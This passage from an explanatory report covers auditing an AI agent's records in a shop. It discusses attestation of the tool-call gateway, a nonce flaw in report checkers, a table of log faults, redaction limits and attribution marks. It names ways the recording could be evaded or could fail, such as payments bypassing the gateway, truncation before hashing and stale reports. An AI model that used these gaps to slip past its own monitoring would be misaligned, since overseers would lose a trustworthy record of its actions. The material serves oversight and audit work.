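Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this for the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls, because it would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they leave it to future work. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a working system with a similar structure. A publicly known program handles the agent's inputs, outputs and any tool calls, and returns a newly signed report with each reply. The agent itself can stay private. The system is meant to prove that a safety filter ran, but a recorder could occupy the same position.

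Attestation would make it hard for the shop to secretly switch off recording inside the gateway. It would not reveal payments that bypassed the gateway or show that the approved code had no errors. The attestation report describes the software at launch, so it may not reveal a later change. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the list of approved versions.

The software that checks the reports can also have faults. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes one in a widely available open-source checker. The fault concerns the random number that a checker sends to prevent anyone from passing off an old report as new. Work on agent records is at an early stage. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, combines attestation with packages of evidence about an agent's actions, but leaves the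 hardware-based study for later. For the shop, the payment provider's list is a cheaper check and also shows whether the money moved.

### Common faults and how they show

| Fault | How it shows | What may settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock drift | A reply is dated before its request, or two logs differ by a steady amount | A note of each clock's error, made at the stop |
| Truncated replies | Payloads end mid-sentence, or many have exactly the same length | The sender's copy |
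| Shared account | An outside record has actions under the agent's account that the log lacks | The network address or program that made the request |
| Lost key | The entry's hash matches, but nobody can open the payload | A backup key or another party's copy |
| Excessive redaction | The same field is blank in every entry, and a question has no answer | The encrypted original, if it still exists |

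Hash checks don't detect truncation if the recorder shortened a reply before hashing it, which is one reason to read a sample of the recorded replies. The auditor needs the record of the deletion to tell a lost key from one that the shop destroyed on schedule.

Missing evidence doesn't prove that something never happened. If the shop lost an hour of its approval log, the auditor can't conclude that nobody approved the refunds in that hour. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate failure and leaving open whether the refunds were approved.

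Redaction can do similar damage to an otherwise complete log. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can check the rule from the log, however many events the log records. For example, if the shop had removed every order number, an auditor could not tell whether two refunds to the same customer were for one kettle or two.

Such information is hard to recover afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in each agent's text as it is generated. After researchers removed all the agents' names, the method still attributed 21% to 24% of the text correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. It works only if the marks were there from the start, and it can't restore a missing order number.

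The shop should record each fault it finds, along with who will fix it and by when. Brandy Wityak told Help Net Security that companies have had trouble with regulators and insurers after documenting that they needed a control and then not introducing it. If a fix has to wait, she advises writing down the reason, the temporary safeguards and the date of the next review. Once the second agent's calls reach the recorder, the shop should repeat the rehearsal with a new reader, because the first reader now knows about the e-mail.
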